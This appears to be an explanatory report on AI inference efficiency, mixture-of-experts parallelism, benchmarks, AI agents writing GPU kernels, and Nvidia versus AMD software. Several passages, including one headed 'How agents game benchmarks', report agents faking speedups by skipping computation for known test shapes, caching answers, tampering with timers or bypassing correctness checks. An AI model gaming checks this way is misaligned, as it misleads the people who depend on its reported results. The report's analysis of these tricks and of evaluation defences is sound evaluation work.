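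### Experts spread over many chips

Most large models are now mixtures of experts. In each mixture-of-experts layer of R1, a small router sends every token to 8 of 256 experts, which are parallel blocks of weights. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Different tokens go to different experts, though, so a large batch still requires nearly all the weights.

An eight-GPU server holds 256/8 = 32 experts per layer on each GPU. A simple way to add capacity is to add more servers, each with a full copy of the model. Wide expert parallelism instead spreads one set of experts over all the servers. With 64 GPUs, each holds 256/64 = 4 experts per layer.

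Spreading a model's experts over 64 GPUs instead of eight frees memory during decode. If the experts have 640 billion weights of one byte each, their share of each GPU's memory falls from 80 to 10 gigabytes, and the other 70 can hold KV caches for about 240 more prompts of 8,192 tokens. Each expert also processes more tokens each time its weights are read. If every GPU contributes 64 tokens to a step and each token goes to eight of 256 experts, each expert receives an average of 16 tokens with eight GPUs and 128 with 64. At two operations per one-byte weight for each token, arithmetic intensity rises from 32 to 256 operations per byte.

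Every layer now has to send tokens to other GPUs and collect the results. Inside Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 50–100 over the network between ordinary servers. A batch of four tokens reaches at most 32 of the 256 experts, so some GPUs sit idle. For batches this small, it is better to split every expert's matrices across all GPUs.

Nvidia reports up to 2.28 times the output per GPU from using wider groups of GPUs (Shan et al.). The test used DeepSeek-V3.2 in FP4 on a GB200 rack and compared groups of 16 or 32 GPUs with groups of 4 or 8. Wider groups don't speed up attention, which still has to read every user's KV cache, so output per GPU rises much less than the number of tokens per expert.

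### What made DeepSeek-V3 cheap to train

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report puts the total at 2.79 million GPU hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. The dollar figure alarmed investors in chip firms, but it excludes earlier research and experiments.

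DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in FP8, which has twice the peak rate of BF16. Because training is more sensitive to rounding than inference, the engineers gave each group of 128 activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and each 128 × 128 block of weights its own scale. The H800's matrix units also added up FP8 products with too little precision, so the kernels moved the partial sums to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic units after every 128 products. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a BF16 run's.

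The experts were spread across 64 GPUs in eight servers, and sending tokens between them took about as long as the computation. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that each chip computed one group of examples while another was in transit. If transfer and computation take equally long, overlapping them perfectly doubles the speed. The engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks for the transfers and wrote part of the code in PTX, a low-level language beneath CUDA, so that the transfers would interfere less with the other blocks.

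Comparing DeepSeek-V3's throughput per GPU with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B helps show how much of its low training cost these changes explain. Training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active weights takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the 2.66 million GPU hours of the main run, that is 343 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 35% of the H800's BF16 peak and 17% of its FP8 peak. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and 30.8 million GPU hours on H100s, according to Meta, or 342 TFLOP/s per GPU.

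DeepSeek and Meta got the same amount of arithmetic out of each GPU. DeepSeek used roughly one-eleventh of the GPU hours almost entirely because its model is designed to need far fewer operations per token. Its low-level optimisation let a model that is hard to distribute across GPUs run at the rate of a simpler one, despite slower links between the chips. Without FP8 and the overlap of communication with computation, the run might have taken three or four times as long, but it would still have used far fewer GPU hours than Meta's.

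### One chip, measured again and again

Engines change every few days, so a single comparison soon goes out of date. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, therefore runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that repeats its tests when someone changes a configuration or releases new software. For each combination of model, chip, engine and number format, it varies the number of requests in progress at once (the concurrency). It records interactivity and throughput at each level and draws a curve through the best points.

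The standard test uses prompts of random text, usually 8,192 tokens long, and answers of 1,024 tokens. It does not reuse KV caches between requests, so real services can do better. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added recorded sessions of coding agents, which *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes. The median prompt in these sessions has 140,000 tokens, nearly all of which could come from the cache. The full benchmark runs on more than 1,000 chips, with public logs and an accuracy check at every point. Nvidia and AMD provide access to hardware and help tune their own results, so neither has to rely on a rival to set up its chips well, but both have a reason to optimise for this particular test.

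*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracks the performance of DeepSeek-V4 Pro on several chips after the model's release in April 2026. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* (2026) covers one of those chips, the GB300, in more detail. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* and *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* (both 2026) cover AMD's MI355X.

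| Chip and model | Period | Gain in throughput per GPU | First version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200, DeepSeek R1 | 4 months | none | already near the chip's limit | Patel and colleagues |
| B200, DeepSeek R1 | 4 months | up to 2 times | worked well | Patel and colleagues |
| B200, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 6 weeks | about 1.7 times | worked well | Shan and colleagues |
| B300, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | under a week | 3 times | worked | Shan and colleagues |
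| GB300, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | April to June 2026 | 5 times, with speculative decoding added | worked | PyTorch |
| MI355X, Qwen3.5 | 3 months | 4.9 times at peak, up to 19 elsewhere | lacked some fast kernels | SemiAnalysis |
| MI355X, Kimi K2.5 | 25 days | 7.7 times at peak | bypassed the fast attention kernel | SemiAnalysis |
| MI355X, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 26 days | 33 times at peak | barely usable | SemiAnalysis |

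The size of the gain depends mostly on how bad the first version was. Where a chip ran a model properly from the start, a few weeks or months of work improved performance by a factor of one to three. The GB300's fivefold gain is an exception, but its June version used speculative decoding and its April version did not. The B300 gained from a new kernel that handles all its experts at once, and from expert groups of four GPUs instead of eight, which shows that wider groups are not always better on an eight-GPU server.

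SemiAnalysis's headline gain of 110.5 times for the last row of the table compares a first run that handled 8 requests at once with a later one that handled 256. On the first day, the same chip had already produced 3.3 times as much with 64 requests as with 8, so peak throughput rose by a factor of 33. The first version also ran in FP8 and used generic PyTorch code in place of several missing kernels, while the later versions ran in FP4. Between the 2 May and 21 May versions, which both used FP4, throughput at 10 to 20 tokens a second per user still rose 11 to 14 times as AMD's engineers replaced and merged kernels.

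### The 18-fold gain for Kimi K2.5

Shan and colleagues also mention that interactivity, the speed each user gets, improved by up to 18 times on the MI355X in under 30 days for Kimi K2.5, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. SemiAnalysis's detailed record shows a maximum of 15.6 times. With four simultaneous requests, each user's speed rose 12-fold, from 6.6 to 78.9 tokens a second. The 15.6 figure compares the old and new software at equal total throughput, which took about 62 simultaneous requests on the old version and four on the new one.

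The initial setup had a software fault. Kimi K2.5 has 64 attention heads, so splitting them across eight GPUs gives each GPU eight. AMD's fast attention kernel accepted only 16 or 128 heads per GPU, so vLLM used a much slower generic kernel instead. A change to vLLM fixed this by repeating the eight heads to make 16, and better-tuned matrix kernels also helped. The problem also occurred outside the benchmark. The cloud provider Vultr told its customers to switch off AMD's fast kernels for this model because of unsupported head counts.

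Most of the 18-fold gain therefore reflects how slow the fallback was. Further work produced a much smaller improvement. AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark* reports a peak of 5,370 tokens a second per GPU for Kimi K2.5 and its close successors, twice the 2,687 that SemiAnalysis measured after the repair. In February 2026, before any of this, AMD credited its optimised kernels with only 8–20% more throughput than standard configurations on a single machine, according to Shan and colleagues.

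### Can three doublings make 100?

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, believes that the largest gains come from designing the model, the software and the chip together. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a podcast interview from 2026, he argues that a doubling at each of the three levels can yield a 100-fold gain instead of an eightfold one. He does not break down the 100-fold figure, and says the contributions are hard to separate.

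Batching, paging, speculative decoding, disaggregation and wide expert parallelism leave a model's output unchanged apart from small rounding differences, and an operator can apply them to a finished model. Lower precision changes the numbers in the model. Sparser experts or a form of attention that needs less compute make it a different model, which somebody has to train. Because these last three methods change the model, their speedups count only if the answers remain as good.

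Faulty software can blur this distinction. Shan and colleagues report that, until March 2026, combining disaggregation with one method of dividing up attention made R1 score close to zero on GSM8K on AMD chips, although neither technique should have changed the answers. Engineers also removed a check from Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM that had stopped DeepSeek-V4 Pro from running with a kernel of the wrong size. For over a week, the engine produced invalid text at its default settings without showing an error message.

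Gains multiply when they affect separate quantities. A chip's tokens per second equal its peak rate times its utilisation, divided by the operations per token. Doubling the peak with FP4, doubling utilisation with better software and halving the operations with a sparser model therefore multiplies output by eight. Gains that use the same idle capacity combine to less than their product. Batching and speculative decoding both fill idle arithmetic units. In the earlier example, a factor of 32 from batching and 2.95 from speculation combine to give 74, rather than their product of 94.

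Three doublings can yield more than an eightfold gain only if one change makes another possible. For example, FP4 arithmetic units do nothing for a model that needs 16 bits, and wide expert parallelism works poorly without fast links. But a change that depends on another achieves little by itself, so it is misleading to count it as a doubling that combines well with others. Patel's own example is that DeepSeek shaped V3's experts for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and that Google's TPUs run the model badly. This is good evidence that a mismatch substantially reduces performance, but it doesn't show how much a good match adds to three separate doublings.

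InferenceX does report a 100-fold advantage, for GB300 racks over H100s at 116 tokens a second per user, a speed the H100s could barely reach. The GB300 system also has a different chip, much larger groups of fast-linked GPUs and FP4 in place of FP8. In tokens per dollar, Blackwell's advantage over Hopper ranged from 9.7 times at 40 tokens a second to 65 times at 116, so it depends heavily on the required speed. In the interview, Patel puts the hardware gain from Hopper to Blackwell at about 30 times for DeepSeek's model.

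He also says that improvements to models have contributed more than hardware or the software in between, and that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 60-fold a year. Much of that fall comes from small new models that match large old ones. Those savings do not make an existing model run faster. Labs that fit each new model closely to one generation of chips also give up some of the benefit on older hardware, where Patel says such models run rather poorly.

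## Can AI agents write faster kernels, and do the gains survive in working systems?

Few programmers can write fast kernels, and each new chip, number format and type of layer requires more kernels. Since 2025, companies and universities have been trying to hand the work to language models. Kernels are well suited to automation because a computer can automatically check whether a kernel gives the right answer and measure how long it takes.

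### How an agent writes a kernel

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a file editor and a command line, and act on the results. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *D2K-BENCH*, gave each agent up to 350 turns per task, in a loop that is typical of the field:

1. The agent reads the task, which consists of a slow but correct PyTorch version of the operation, the shapes of its inputs and the permitted error.
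2. It writes a kernel and compiles it. If the compiler reports errors, the agent corrects them.
3. A test program runs the kernel and compares its output with PyTorch's.
4. If the outputs match, the test program times the kernel. The agent can also run a profiler, for instance to see whether the arithmetic units are waiting for memory.
5. The agent chooses a change, such as a different tile size or another fusion, and goes back to step 2.

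When the turns run out, the system keeps the fastest correct version.

*Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (Han, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the repetition adds. It split the loop among four agents that plan, write, compile and debug, and tested them on 50 operations in two number formats. With three rounds of revision and up to three repairs in each, kernels from OpenAI's small model o4-mini beat the simple starting kernel in 94% of cases. The share fell to 77% without repairs and to 74% with one round. Profiler data added only four percentage points. The average cost was 27 cents per kernel.

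More feedback does not always help an agent write faster kernels. *CuTeGen* (Saba, Li and colleagues, 2026) withholds profiler data from its agent until a matrix kernel has a sound overall structure, because a model that sees the data earlier tends to adjust the tile sizes of a poor design. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten successive revisions of one kernel with ten independent attempts. Revision produced more correct kernels, but independent attempts produced faster ones on average with all three models tested. The revising models spent many turns repairing their first design instead of trying another. The paper's own agent therefore restarts periodically, keeping only a short list of lessons.

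### The first results

The most widely used test is *KernelBench* (2025), a set of 250 PyTorch programs. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short chains of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. In the original experiments of February 2025, models had one attempt per task and no feedback. On average, they wrote a correct kernel that was faster than PyTorch in fewer than 20% of tasks.

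In the same month, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent it said made PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers tried the kernels and found that some of the speedups were not real. Sakana then corrected its claims and acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code that let some kernels bypass the correctness check. In Zeng and colleagues' later comparison, the AI CUDA Engineer averaged a speedup of 1.36 times on KernelBench's Level 2.

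In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, an agent that keeps a collection of programs, uses language models to propose changes to them, tests the results automatically and builds on the best. It found a better way to choose tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. The kernel became 23% faster and training time fell by 1%. These gains are much smaller than Sakana's, but AlphaEvolve started with a kernel that experts had already tuned, and Google reported the effect on a real training run.

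### Agents against human experts

The 2026 models are much better at this. In October 2026, Li and colleagues compared kernels written by five of them with kernels written by human experts on 26 tasks, using Nvidia's B200. The expert kernels came from systems such as vLLM, SGLang and FlashAttention. Each agent worked on every task twice, once unaided and once with a written explanation of the experts' design but not their code.

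The scores below are geometric mean speedups over the first correct kernel that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote for each task. The geometric mean of n speedups is the nth root of their product. A task without a correct kernel counts as a speedup of 0.5.

| Kernels by | Unaided | With the experts' design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
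| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| Human experts | 2.33 | – |

Without help, GPT-6 Astra's kernels were about 15% faster than the experts', and with the explanation they were 43% faster. The other models' kernels were slower than the experts' even with guidance, though Claude Opus 4.8 came very close. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, since they could tailor their kernels to the 85 combinations of task and input in the test, while a library kernel has to serve many others. Li and colleagues timed each kernel alone, so their results don't show how much a working model would gain.

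In one task, experts reduced the computation by restructuring the calculation, a change that tuning the direct method would not have found. The task uses Muon, a method for updating weights during training, which applies the same kind of update five times to a matrix, here one of 4,096 × 11,008 numbers. The direct method needs ten multiplications involving this matrix. The experts' version combines several updates in square matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and applies them to the large matrix together. It needs only four of the large multiplications, plus some extra small ones that each take about 37% as much computation.

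Here too, the size of a speedup depends on the baseline. The experts' kernels were about 42 times as fast as the plain PyTorch versions of the same tasks, so an agent's kernel could be 20 times as fast as PyTorch and still only about half as fast as the experts'.

### Agents against the hardware limit

To avoid depending on somebody's earlier software, evaluators can compare a kernel with the roofline. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from Nvidia, took 235 problems from 124 AI models and calculated the shortest possible time for each on a B200. They score a kernel by the following formula, in which each term is a running time:

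score = (baseline − limit) / [(kernel − limit) + (baseline − limit)]

A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Nvidia's own agent reached a median score of 0.732, although it could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages. A kernel with that score removes about 63% of the baseline's time above the limit. If the limit is 10 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, the kernel takes 43, more than four times the limit, so a score of 0.732 does not mean that it runs at 73% of the chip's peak.

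Lin and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and how close it came to the limit. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times the minimum time.

The calculated limit assumes the same arithmetic as the PyTorch version, so kernels that use the shortcut for Muon can run faster than the limit. The formula can then give scores above 1 or even below 0, so Li and colleagues decided not to report these scores.

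The lowest scores come from Atrex-Bench, a benchmark of 30 operations in 440 shapes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built it for *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* from records of the workloads on Alibaba's inference clusters, which have more than 10,000 accelerators. A model's score is the share of the roofline that its kernels reach, weighted by how much production time each operation takes. GPT-5.5 came first of six models with 10.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 5.9%.

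On the median operation for which it had a correct kernel, GPT-5.5 reached 85% of the speed of Alibaba's production kernel, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 99%, so the agents' kernels were not generally a tenth as fast as human ones. The agents fell furthest behind on compute-bound operations, which take up much of the production time. Claude Opus 4.7 typically reached 21% of the roofline on memory-bound operations but only 0.9% on compute-bound ones, which depend more on tiling and overlap. GPT-5.5 reached 7.4% on compute-bound operations.

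The test was also deliberately hard. Yang and colleagues made the models write in FlyDSL, a language almost absent from their training data, for a non-Nvidia chip that the paper does not name. In a small case study, they gave an agent a library of reference kernels and optimisation advice. One model's kernels then rose from 28% to 42% of the roofline and beat Alibaba's own on both attention operations. Unfamiliarity with the language and the chip therefore explains at least part of the low scores. The six models are also older than GPT-6 Astra.

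A third baseline is cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix kernels. Han and colleagues report that their agents matched or beat highly optimised libraries such as cuBLAS in several cases. But their comparison with cuBLAS used a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. With four-byte numbers, it performs two operations for every eight bytes it reads, which makes it memory-bound. The test ran on an RTX 4090, a gaming card. The speedup of up to 1.8 times is useful, but it doesn't show whether the agents can beat cuBLAS on large matrix multiplications, the main reason people use the library. Han and colleagues also mention CUDA-L2, a 2025 system reported to beat cuBLAS on matrix multiplication itself.

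### When PyTorch runs at its proper speed

Much of the published evidence uses PyTorch as the baseline, and PyTorch's speed depends on its settings. KernelBench normally uses 32-bit numbers, and in its standard test PyTorch multiplies matrices on the GPU's general-purpose units. A setting called TF32 moves this work to the much faster matrix units, which can make a large multiplication up to eight times as fast, with a small loss of precision. A kernel whose only improvement is to use the matrix units will therefore look like a large improvement over PyTorch on the slower setting.

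*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) switched TF32 on for the PyTorch baseline and added hidden correctness tests. Seven models each had five attempts at every problem, without feedback, on Nvidia's H200. In the standard test, the kernels of the best model, GPT-5.5, were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. With both changes, they averaged 0.88 times PyTorch's speed, although GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems.

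At Level 2, the new setting caused nearly all of the drop, cutting the average from 1.67 to 0.88. The hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. They mattered more at Level 1, where they exposed kernels that worked only on the usual test data. One Level 1 problem is to implement ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the test's input shape and returned the input without computing anything, for an apparent speedup of 374 times. A real ReLU kernel has to read and write every number, so such a gain would be possible only if PyTorch used less than 0.3% of the memory bandwidth.

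Current agents can do better than the result of 0.88 suggests. The models had no chance to test and revise their kernels, and in BF16, the format in which PyTorch uses the matrix units anyway, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 at Level 2. But even the corrected baseline ran operations one at a time, without the fusion that PyTorch's compiler provides. 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels also used more memory than PyTorch, which would leave less room for KV caches in an inference service.

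### From fast kernels to working models

Kernels have to be tested in real models to find out whether the gains last. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), from the software company Snowflake and several universities, did this on a large scale in *FASTKERNELS*. Their benchmark has 384 tasks from 47 types of model, including language models, image generators and a program that predicts protein structures. Its baselines are the kernels in production software such as vLLM, so an agent has to beat code that companies already use.

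The tasks build on one another, from single operations to fused operations, whole layers and complete models. Five agents spent a total of 6,900 agent-hours on the parts of 11 of these models, using B200 GPUs. Two were the general coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Two others, AKO and KDA, add planning, testing and review to such tools. The fifth, Dr. Kernel, is a model trained specifically to write kernels.

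The table shows average speedups over the production kernels when the agents worked on each part separately. For whole models, Oliaro and colleagues removed every kernel that crashed the model or ruined its output, then counted speedups only for models that ran correctly.

| Agent | Single operations | Fused operations | Whole layers | Whole models | Models that ran correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
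| AKO | 1.84 | 3.35 | 6.48 | 1.15 | 7 of 11 |
| Claude Code | 1.81 | 2.66 | 4.74 | 1.09 | 6 of 11 |
| KDA | 1.64 | 2.56 | 3.05 | 1.13 | 11 of 11 |
| Codex | 1.62 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 0.96 | 5 of 11 |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 9 of 11 |

Four of the five agents achieved kernel-level speedups of 1.6 to about 6.6 times, but none made whole models more than 1.25 times as fast overall. AKO reached 1.25 in a separate trial, in which agents wrote the larger kernels on top of their own smaller ones. The gains were very uneven. The object detector YOLOv10 became up to 2.2 times as fast and the protein model OpenFold3 up to 1.7 times, while language models stayed within 6% of their speed with production kernels. Companies spend most of their inference computing on language models, and human programmers have already tuned those models' kernels heavily.

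Only 22 of the 110 sets of kernels (20%) worked correctly without changes. Each agent had produced two sets of winning kernels for each of the 11 models. Most of the failures with a known cause came from conflicts with PyTorch's compiler or from input shapes that the kernel-level tests had never used. Some kernels passed every check in isolation but made the image generator FLUX produce only texture.

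Kernels that worked alone also interfered with one another. When an agent's layer kernels ran on top of its own smaller kernels, 37% of the winning layer kernels gave wrong results. Having agents write the layer kernels with the smaller ones already in place raised the number of correct winners from 45 to 80.

The ranking changed too. Claude Code's kernels were at least as fast as KDA's at every level, but all 11 models ran with KDA's kernels and only six ran with Claude Code's. KDA's combined score for speed, correctness and coverage was three times Claude Code's. KDA uses the same Claude model as Claude Code, so the difference comes from its extra planning and review steps.

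### Amdahl's law

Even a kernel that works perfectly speeds up only its own share of the work. Suppose a program spends a fraction f of its time in one kernel, and somebody makes that kernel s times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − f of the original time and the kernel now takes f/s, so

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967, and it is known as Amdahl's law.

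AlphaEvolve's result implies a value for f, the kernel's original share of training time. Training time fell to 0.99 of its old value when the kernel became 1.23 times as fast, so 1 − f + f/1.23 = 0.99. This gives f = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23), or about 0.053. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have shortened training by only about 5%.

Yang and colleagues' production records show which kernels are most worth improving. The largest attention operation accounts for 36% of the total time spent in the benchmark's operations. Doubling its speed would make those operations 1.22 times as fast overall, and no kernel for it could make them more than 1.56 times as fast. RMS normalisation, a simple rescaling step, accounts for 2.5% of the time. Making it ten times as fast would increase overall speed by 2.3%, less than the gain from making the attention operation 7% faster.

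Amdahl's law explains only part of why the speedup shrank in FastKernels. If the new kernels ran 6.6 times faster, an overall speedup of 1.25 implies that they covered 24% of the running time. But some of the kernels replaced whole layers, where a model normally spends most of its time. Oliaro and colleagues had to remove many of the kernels, and an average over layers from very different models can hide small gains in the layers that matter most.

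The speedup s can also shrink inside the model. Zeng and colleagues describe a kernel for an image-recognition layer that was much faster than the original when they timed it alone but made the complete model slower. In the separate test, both versions had to fetch their inputs from memory. In the model, the previous layer had just produced those inputs, so they were still in the chip's cache, and the new kernel's way of reading memory no longer gave it an advantage. Predicting the overall effect requires measuring both f and s in the running system.

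### How averages mislead

Zeng and colleagues' results on the 100 tasks in KernelBench's Level 2 show how much the choice of average matters. With the model GLM-5 on an A100, their agent's kernels had an arithmetic mean speedup over PyTorch of 22.2×, but a geometric mean of 2.7× and a median of 1.7×.

A few huge values can produce this pattern. Suppose three kernels are no faster than before and a fourth is 85 times as fast. The arithmetic mean speedup is 22, the geometric mean is 3.0 and the median is 1. If all four kernels originally took equally long, Amdahl's law with f = 0.25 gives a speedup of 1.33 for the whole program. Even the geometric mean, which most researchers now prefer, is far above the speedup a user would see.

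The huge values may not be real improvements either. Zhang and colleagues excluded three Level 2 problems from their test because the correct output is zero for every input. A kernel can "solve" these problems by writing zeros. Zeng and colleagues used all 100 problems, so these three may account for some of their largest speedups.

An average speedup can also hide how often an agent fails to produce a faster kernel. Saba and colleagues report an average speedup of 1.71 over PyTorch on 209 tasks, but only 76 of their agent's kernels (36%) were faster than PyTorch.

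### How agents game benchmarks

An agent that repeatedly revises a kernel to raise its score may find a way to do so without making the computation faster. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agent's submissions for this. Some kernels stored the answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs. Others moved work outside the timed period or replaced the timing function. Like the false ReLU kernel, these kernels all exploit a difference between the test and real use.

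A less obvious form is to pass the task to existing software. Yang and colleagues asked for kernels in FlyDSL, and 85% of Qwen3.7-Max's passed the correctness tests, but on average its programs spent only 44% of their running time in FlyDSL code. The rest was spent in PyTorch or the chip maker's ready-made kernels. Such programs may still satisfy users, but they are poor evidence that the model can write kernels.

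Evaluators respond by making the test less predictable and harder to tamper with. They change the input values between runs, clear the cache, run each kernel in a separate process and check that the timing functions are still the original ones. A second language model scans the code for suspicious patterns, and people review the most important results. The roofline also helps, because a kernel that beats the calculated limit either uses a better algorithm, like the one for Muon, or skips some of the work.

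These defences seem to catch most cases. After correcting the baseline and adding hidden tests, Zhang and colleagues had two language models examine the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. They found four real shortcuts. But an agent that learns which hidden test it failed could adapt to that test too, so evaluators have to withhold those details.

### What to ask about a reported speedup

Six questions help to judge a claim about faster AI software, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

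1. What was the baseline? Zeng and colleagues report that their agent made ten language models 7 times as fast on average on an H100. The baseline was PyTorch running one operation at a time, which no large inference service would use. Against FlashAttention, their attention kernels did about as well for some text lengths and worse for others.

2. Did both versions use the same number format? Shorter numbers can make a kernel faster without any better programming, so if the formats differ, the claim should come with a test of the model's accuracy.

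3. Which inputs did the test use? Both the shapes and the values matter. Oliaro and colleagues compared real requests with random tokens in one mixture-of-experts model and found that only 4 of the 16 busiest experts were the same.

4. How did the testers check correctness? A few random inputs can miss serious faults. A kernel that reads slightly beyond the end of its data may work in a separate test, where the neighbouring memory happens to be accessible, and crash inside a complete model.

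5. How much faster did the whole system become? If a claim gives only the kernel-level speedup, Amdahl's law and the kernel's share of the running time give a rough upper limit. Memory use belongs here as well.

6. Who measured it, and can others repeat the test? Nvidia and Alibaba both evaluated agents of their own, but they published their benchmarks, so outsiders can check the results. Google measured AlphaEvolve's 1% on its own training runs, which nobody else can repeat.

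## How much of Nvidia's advantage over AMD is software?

In autumn 2026 Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue was more than 12 times AMD's. Both firms design GPUs, neither owns a factory, and their chips have similar peak computing rates. Comparing them is therefore the best available test of how much of Nvidia's advantage comes from its software.

### Two chips with the same roofline

AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's B200 have almost the same roofline, so differences in their speed come from software or other hardware features. The figures below are for the chips as Meta runs them.

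| | AMD MI350X | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate in BF16 | 2,300 TFLOP/s | 2,250 TFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 180 GB |
| Fast links to other GPUs | 538 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Fast on-chip memory per processor block | 160 KB | 256 KB |
| Power limit | 1,000 W | 750 W |

AMD leads in memory capacity and Nvidia in links between chips, so comparing their performance still mixes the effects of software and system design. Measuring how much faster new software makes the same AMD chip isolates the effect of software, but doesn't show how far the chip remains behind Nvidia's.

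### Meta's recommendation models

Meta, which made both measurements, runs Nvidia and AMD GPUs alongside its own chips, partly to avoid depending on one supplier. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang et al., October 2026), the paper from Meta and AMD, describes how Meta moved training of its recommendation models to tens of thousands of MI350Xs. These models predict which posts and adverts a user will respond to. They combine huge tables, which hold a list of numbers for each user or item, with matrix multiplications of many shapes.

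AMD's tools translate CUDA code into HIP, AMD's equivalent. Most translated programs run with little manual work, but they still contain choices that suit Nvidia's chips. For example, AMD's communication library used a message format that writes 128 bytes at a time, and AMD's chips split each write across two 64-byte cache lines. A new format with 64-byte messages doubled the speed of two common exchanges between GPUs. With further changes, the library went from half the speed of Nvidia's to within 10–15% of it.

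Another slowdown came from many threads adding to the same total, which the chip has to do one addition at a time. The MI350X has eight compute dies whose separate caches must coordinate these additions, and in bad cases it was more than ten times slower than the B200. Meta's engineers rewrote one such kernel so that each block of 1,024 threads first adds up its own results and then makes a single addition to the total. This cut the time in a typical test from 9.0 to 2.1 milliseconds. AMD's hardware makes these additions slow, but most of the lost time came from code that made far more of them than necessary.

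For one model that ranks posts in a feed, the changes together raised training throughput to 1.5 times that of the direct port. Larger batches, storing intermediate values instead of recomputing them, and better placement of the tables contributed a factor of 1.26, and faster kernels contributed the remaining factor of about 1.19. More than half of the gain therefore came from software that used AMD's larger memory, and the same changes would not all fit in a B200's memory.

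Zhang and colleagues then compared the two chips on ten production models, with equal numbers of GPUs and equal batch sizes. The MI350X's throughput averaged 101.2% of the B200's (geometric mean). Results for individual models ranged from 82% to 130%, with a median of 97%, and six of the ten ran more slowly on the AMD chip.

The 1.5 describes a single model and includes larger batches, which the ten-model test behind the 101% excluded. Dividing 101% by 1.5 therefore doesn't show that AMD's chips started at 67% of the B200's speed. With larger batches, the MI350X did better on three of the ten models, and on one of them its speed rose from 94% to 110% of the B200's.

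The two chips' times differed more on individual kernels than in total. The next table gives the MI350X's time for each kind of work, with the B200's time set to 1.

| Kind of kernel | MI350X time relative to B200 |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 1.3–1.7 |
| Generated by PyTorch's compiler | 0.99–1.22 |
| Table look-ups and updates | 0.61–1.04 |
| Hand-written in Triton | 0.48–0.94 |

AMD's worst result, in matrix multiplication, has a hardware cause and a software cause. The MI350X has no units for the TF32 number format, so it emulates each TF32 multiplication with three BF16 multiplications. This explains most of the deficit on the model that reached only 82%. Nvidia's cuBLAS library is also more mature than AMD's and handles irregular matrix shapes better.

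### How far Meta's result carries

Meta had used and tuned Nvidia's chips for years, so the B200 was not a weak baseline. But Meta limits it to 750 watts so that air can cool it, while Nvidia's usual version runs at 1,000 watts. At full power, it would probably be faster on models that require a lot of arithmetic. If the B200 and AMD's MI350X both draw their full power limits, the B200 does nearly a third more work per watt. Meta also lets the MI350X exceed its limit in short bursts, averaging up to 1.36 times the limit over 50 milliseconds, which makes training 3–6% faster.

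Zhang and colleagues reply that power is a small part of the total cost and that the MI350X is cheaper to own. For Meta, then, AMD matches Nvidia's speed at a lower cost, but whether it matches depends on how Meta powers and cools its machines.

Recommendation models are also a favourable case for AMD. Large language models spend more of their time on big matrix multiplications, where the MI350X did worse than the B200. In a separate test on NanoGPT, a small language model, compiler-generated kernels were still 30% slower on AMD. Meta has trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs but has left a detailed account of their performance for later.

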